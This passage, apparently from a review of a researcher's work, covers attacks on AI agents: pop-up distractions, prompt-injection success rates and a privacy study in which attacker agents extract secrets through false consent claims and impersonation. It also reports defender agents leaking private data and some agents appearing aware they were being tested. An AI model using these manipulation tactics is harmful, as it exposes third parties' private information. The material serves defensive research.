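| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 22.4 | 15.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.0 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 1.4 |

The agents sometimes clicked on a pop-up even when it was not covering the button they needed. This fits the result with blank pop-ups in Zhang's study and suggests that clutter, rather than deception, caused part of the damage there. The starting scores are low here too, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

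Sun and colleagues also tried something close to Zhang's first recommendation. They trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on tasks with disturbances and added a second model to monitor the screen and summarise changes. The success rate rose from 10.3% to 21.5% with pop-ups and from 24.2% to 27.8% on a clean screen. The training tasks came from the same benchmark, so some of the gain may reflect familiarity with its disturbances. Still, the larger improvement with pop-ups suggests that training with disturbances can help.

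### Misleading content and the models of 2026

By 2026, AI companies were running related tests on their own models, usually for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Zhang's pop-ups are a visible form of the same attack. The companies often publish their results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks.

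Early in the year, agents that operated a computer through its screen were still easy to mislead. VentureBeat, citing the February system card for Claude Opus 4.6, reported that a single attempt to mislead the model succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. The same model resisted every attempt in a coding environment.

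Newer models do much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes a test by the security company Gray Swan that used 1,804 attacks from public competitions. Each attack was meant to make the agent do something harmful, such as sending out private data or moving money. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time overall. Agents were still most vulnerable when operating a computer through its screen, where attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% in coding and 0% when using other software tools.

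Among other companies' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result, at 9.2%, and most scored between 24% and 53%. A user's risk therefore depends heavily on which model runs the agent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version in November.

These rates also depend on which attacks the testers use. In July, The Decoder reported a Gray Swan result of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5 within 15 attempts. The September system card gives 4.8% for the same model, after Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the results it reports. Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give false confidence. In a separate coding test, it used an attacking program that had trained on the same scenarios against earlier Claude models. The program made 200 attempts at each scenario and got through to Fable 5.1 at least once in 31 of 40 scenarios,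 or 18 of 40 with extra safeguards.

None of these tests repeats the 2024 experiment. Gray Swan counts an attack as successful only if the agent does something harmful, while Zhang and the co-authors counted every click on a pop-up. A model could do well on the newer test and still waste steps clicking fake buttons, so it is unclear how today's agents would handle the original pop-ups.

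## Privacy leaks between agents and other agent research, 2025 to 2026

In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, Zhang and Yang (2025) studied what happens when one AI agent tries to get private information from another. Unlike a pop-up, which stays the same however the agent reacts, an attacking agent can read the reply and try again. Zhang and Yang expect people's agents to interact more and more, so agents that hold private information will encounter agents that try to obtain it.

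Zhang and Yang released the paper in August 2025, with support from Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences, two philanthropies that fund AI safety research. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, published it in 2026.

### Three agents and a secret

Each simulation has three agents, which play the data subject (the person the information is about), the person who holds the information and the person who wants it. In one scenario, an entrepreneur has told his lawyer about the crimes he is accused of, and the lawyer's pen pal tries to find out what they are. The lawyer's agent is the defender and the pen pal's agent is the attacker.

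These roles come from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. In her view, each setting in which people share information has its own norms, and a breach of privacy occurs when information is passed on in a way those norms don't allow. For example, a lawyer may discuss the accusations with a colleague on the case but not with a pen pal. Zhang and Yang took their norms from PrivacyLens, an earlier benchmark that Yang co-wrote. Each norm specifies the three people, the kind of information and the channel, such as email.

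The agents communicate through imitation versions of Gmail, Facebook, Messenger and Notion. The data subject sends the secrets to the defender and takes no further part, so it cannot give real consent and any disclosure counts as a leak. The attacker and defender then take turns. Another language model checks each of the defender's actions for the listed secrets. It agreed with human annotators on 98.5% of 200 actions.

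The simplest measure is the leak rate, the share of runs in which anything leaks. Zhang and Yang also defined leak velocity to capture how much leaks and how soon. A secret scores 1 if the defender gives it away in its first action, less if it leaks later, and 0 if it never leaks. The score falls with the logarithm of the number of actions, so a delay from the first action to the second lowers it more than a delay from the tenth to the eleventh. A run's leak velocity is the average over its secrets, so it is 0.33 if the defender gives away one of three secrets in its first action and never leaks the other two.

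With GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, in every role, leak velocity averaged 31.2% over 100 scenarios, even though the defender had instructions to "maintain highest privacy standards". Using the larger GPT-4.1 as the defender roughly halved it, to 16.5%, because that model more often refused or asked for the data subject's consent. Using GPT-4.1 only as the attacker raised it to just 33.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and Yang concluded that a better model alone would not produce a strong attack, and that they would have to search for better instructions.

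### Searching for attacks and defences

The search rewrites part of the models' instructions without changing the models themselves. For each scenario, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model from Google, writes 30 instructions for the attacker. The search tests each one in a single run, then gives the best one ten more runs because a single run is a noisy test. Gemini then reads the transcripts with the most leakage and writes improved instructions. Ten rounds take about 400 simulated conversations per scenario.

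The 30 searches usually run separately. But when a round produces a better instruction than any before it, Gemini uses the most successful transcripts from all the searches to revise each one. Sharing transcripts in every round worked less well because the searches became too similar.

Zhang and Yang then kept the attacks fixed and had Gemini improve the defender's instructions. Attacks could be specific to a scenario, but the defender had to use the same instructions in every scenario. They did this twice, using five training scenarios, and later tried the results on the 100 scenarios from the first test. The table shows average leak velocity in percent.

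| Attacker's approach | Defender's approach | Five training scenarios | 100 further scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | General privacy instructions | 3.4 | 31.2 |
| False claims of consent, urgency | General privacy instructions | 76.0 | 49.4 |
| False claims of consent, urgency | Confirm consent with the data subject | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Impersonating the data subject | Confirm consent with the data subject | 42.2 | 17.6 |
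| Impersonating the data subject | Verify identity at each step | 7.1 | 2.9 |

The training scenarios start much lower than the others because they were chosen for leaking very little in response to direct requests. The rise to 76.0% therefore occurred in scenarios where the defender had looked safe.

The attacker impersonated the data subject simply by writing in their name from its own account, and the defender often accepted the message as consent. Zhang and Yang write that this would never work on a human. That is too strong, since phishing emails from the wrong address do fool some people, but the defender was shown the sender's address and could have checked it.

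The final defence is a state machine, a fixed procedure with a few stages and strict rules for moving between them. When a request arrives, the defender asks the data subject for consent and waits. It checks who sent each new message and releases the information only if the data subject consents from their own account. A search for a third attack that would increase leakage again found none.

They also asked a leading language model to write a thorough defence without search. With this defence, the leak velocity was only 1.4% against direct requests but rose to 46.3% after a search for attacks against it. Testing a defence only against simple requests may therefore greatly overstate its strength.

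### Other scenarios, other models and a real browser

Five scenarios are a small basis for a general defence, so the last column of the table reports results for the 100 other scenarios, to which Gemini adapted the attacks it had already found. Impersonation was less than half as effective there, partly because the attacks were poorly adapted. When Gemini had the most successful adapted attacks as a guide, leak velocity rose from 17.6% to 32.4% against the consent rule, but the identity checks held it to 4.9%.

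The attacks also worked on most other defending models, though usually less well than on GPT-4.1 mini, the model they had been developed against. The defence was harder to transfer. For Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, leak velocity under impersonation was higher with the identity checks (11.6%) than with the consent rule (9.4%). Zhang and Yang suspect that weaker models cannot follow such a detailed procedure reliably. If so, a developer who copies the instructions into another agent would have to test them again.

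Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce leaks either. With the consent rule in place, the leak velocity of OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20B under impersonation rose from 11.7% at its lowest reasoning setting to 25.2% at its highest. The models' reasoning typically began with the false claim that they had consent, and further reasoning rarely corrected it.

The researchers tried the impersonation attack in one setting outside the simulation, using GPT-5.1 in OpenAI's Atlas browser with a live Outlook account. The agent revealed a mental-health diagnosis in three of five runs and flagged the message as suspicious in the other two. Five runs are too few to estimate a rate; the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. But the trial shows that the failure can happen with a newer model, a real email service and an agent that works from screenshots.

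### What the defence costs

An agent can avoid every leak by doing nothing, so the researchers also measured how helpful the defender was when the other agent was only making conversation. A language model judged 93.4% of the defender's actions helpful under the original instructions, 88.5% under the consent rule and 31.2% under the identity checks, the strictest defence.

Adding a sentence that told the agent to handle messages promptly if they did not involve sensitive information raised the last figure to 96.2%. Leak velocity under impersonation did not rise (5.2%, compared with 7.1% without the sentence).

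This fix is simple, but small talk is an easy test. A lawyer's agent also has to send confidential files to the right people, and a strict procedure is most likely to interfere with that kind of task. The data subject never replies, so the simulations don't test whether the defender would release information after receiving real consent. Zhang and Yang leave this to future work.

### Later tests of leaks between agents

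Other researchers have since studied leaks in larger groups and in more ordinary work. *Got a Secret?* (2026) simulates a month of interaction among thousands of agents on a social network. Across OpenAI's models, privacy violations rose from about 20% in an existing single-turn test to 45% on the network. Leaks also spread between agents, which Zhang and Yang's three-agent simulations could not have detected. Agents were eight times more likely to disclose something sensitive after seeing another agent do it.

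*AgentLeak* (2026) tests for privacy leaks among agents that work on the same task. Its 1,000 scenarios include ones from health care, finance and law. It checks the agents' messages to each other and their shared memory as well as their final answer. For example, one agent might pass a patient's record to another that doesn't need it, even if the team's final report contains nothing private.

In June 2026, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea published a joint test of three agents (Singapore AISI, 2026). No agent was both fully correct and fully safe in every scenario. The agents often completed the task but looked at information they didn't need or sent it to the wrong person.

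The two institutes also found faults in this kind of testing. Some agents behaved as though they knew they were in a simulation, simulated users sometimes took on the agent's role, and automated judges misread some results. Zhang and Yang's study also relies on simulated people and an automated judge. The judge's task is easier because it only has to spot items from a list, but only the study's five browser runs test whether agents behave the same way outside a simulation.

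EgoNormia, the video benchmark on how to behave around others, covers seven kinds of norm, including privacy, safety, politeness and personal space. The best score on a subset of 200 verified questions was 58%, slightly higher than on the full set, according to the abstract on *Yanzhe Zhang*. Retrieving relevant examples for the model improved its judgement. Zhang is fifth of the seven authors.

### Answering with an interface instead of text

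Zhang also continued to work on models that write web pages. In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model answer a question by creating a new page, whereas Design2Code had asked models to copy an existing one. Someone who wants to learn the piano might get a practice tool with live feedback instead of several paragraphs of advice. Jiaqi Chen and Zhang are joint first authors, and the paper appeared in the *Findings* of ACL 2026.

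The system, which runs on Claude 3.7, first writes down what the user needs. It then plans how the user will move between the parts of the page and uses state machines to specify what each part does when clicked. From this plan it writes several versions of the page. The model scores them out of 100, using criteria it writes for that question, and revises the best one. It stops at a score of 90 or after five rounds. Revision seems to have mattered more than the formal plan. A version with neither won 13% of comparisons with the full system. Adding the plan raised this to 17%, and adding revision as well raised it to 31%.

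Claude wrote 100 questions for a comparison of the interfaces with chat, and 428 recruited people judged the answers. Three people judged each pair of answers, and the majority decided.

| Compared with | Generated interface preferred (%) | Alternative preferred (%) | Tie (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7, text chat | 84 | 12 | 4 |
| GPT-4o, text chat | 69 | 30 | 1 |
| Claude 3.7, asked directly for an interface | 75 | 17 | 8 |
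| Chat, on participants' own questions | 50.8 | 41.1 | 8.2 |

The abstract reports "up to a 72% improvement in human preference" without explaining the figure. It is almost certainly the percentage-point gap between the 84% and 12% in the first row, the most favourable comparison, because the paper describes the third row, 75% against 17%, as a 58% higher win rate. The Claude chat was also weaker than what a customer would have seen, because in 26% of its answers Claude had produced a separate document or small program, which the researchers removed, leaving only text.

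The study in the last row is a better guide to everyday use, because its 76 participants each brought five questions of the kind they normally ask. The gap there shrank to about 10 points. Chen and colleagues treat this as support for their main result. The direction is the same, but the smaller gap also suggests that the 100 written questions suited interfaces unusually well. Some of them asked outright for something visual, such as a display of a company's sales data.

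Appearance also strongly influenced the judges' preferences. Visual appeal was the most common theme in their comments, and when they mentioned credibility, they mostly favoured the interface, even though many thought both answers were reasonable. The paper warns that a polished page could make people trust wrong information.

### Acting in time, and learning to fix software

In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested agents in three games that keep running while the agents think. Zhang is third of the five authors. The agent has to cross a busy road in one game, steer a growing snake in another, and cook with a partner in the third. Each game advances after the agent has generated a set number of tokens, whether or not it has chosen a move.

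Agents that had to answer within each turn coped with time pressure but planned badly. Their average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones. Agents that could think across several turns planned well but acted on old information, and their average score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 as the game sped up. AgileThinker, the system Wen and colleagues built, runs two models at once. One plans at length, while the other reads the unfinished plan and picks a move before each deadline. Its average score fell only to 0.50 on hard games and 0.58 at the highest speed. ICLR published both this paper and the privacy study in 2026.

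AgileThinker divides the time between its two models in advance. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (November 2026), Schneider, Schneider and colleagues instead trained a single model under gradually increasing time pressure, so that it could learn when to stop thinking. On tasks it had not trained on, it averaged 83% of the reward, compared with 18% for AgileThinker. The test put AgileThinker at a disadvantage, because it was built around large DeepSeek models and turns of at least 4,000 tokens but ran here on a small model with turns of 50 to 400. Still, the size of the gap suggests that training can teach an agent to manage its time.

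Zhang was also sixth of ten authors on *SWE-smith* (2025), which produces training tasks for agents that repair software. It plants bugs in working programs and uses the programs' own tests to check whether an agent has fixed them.
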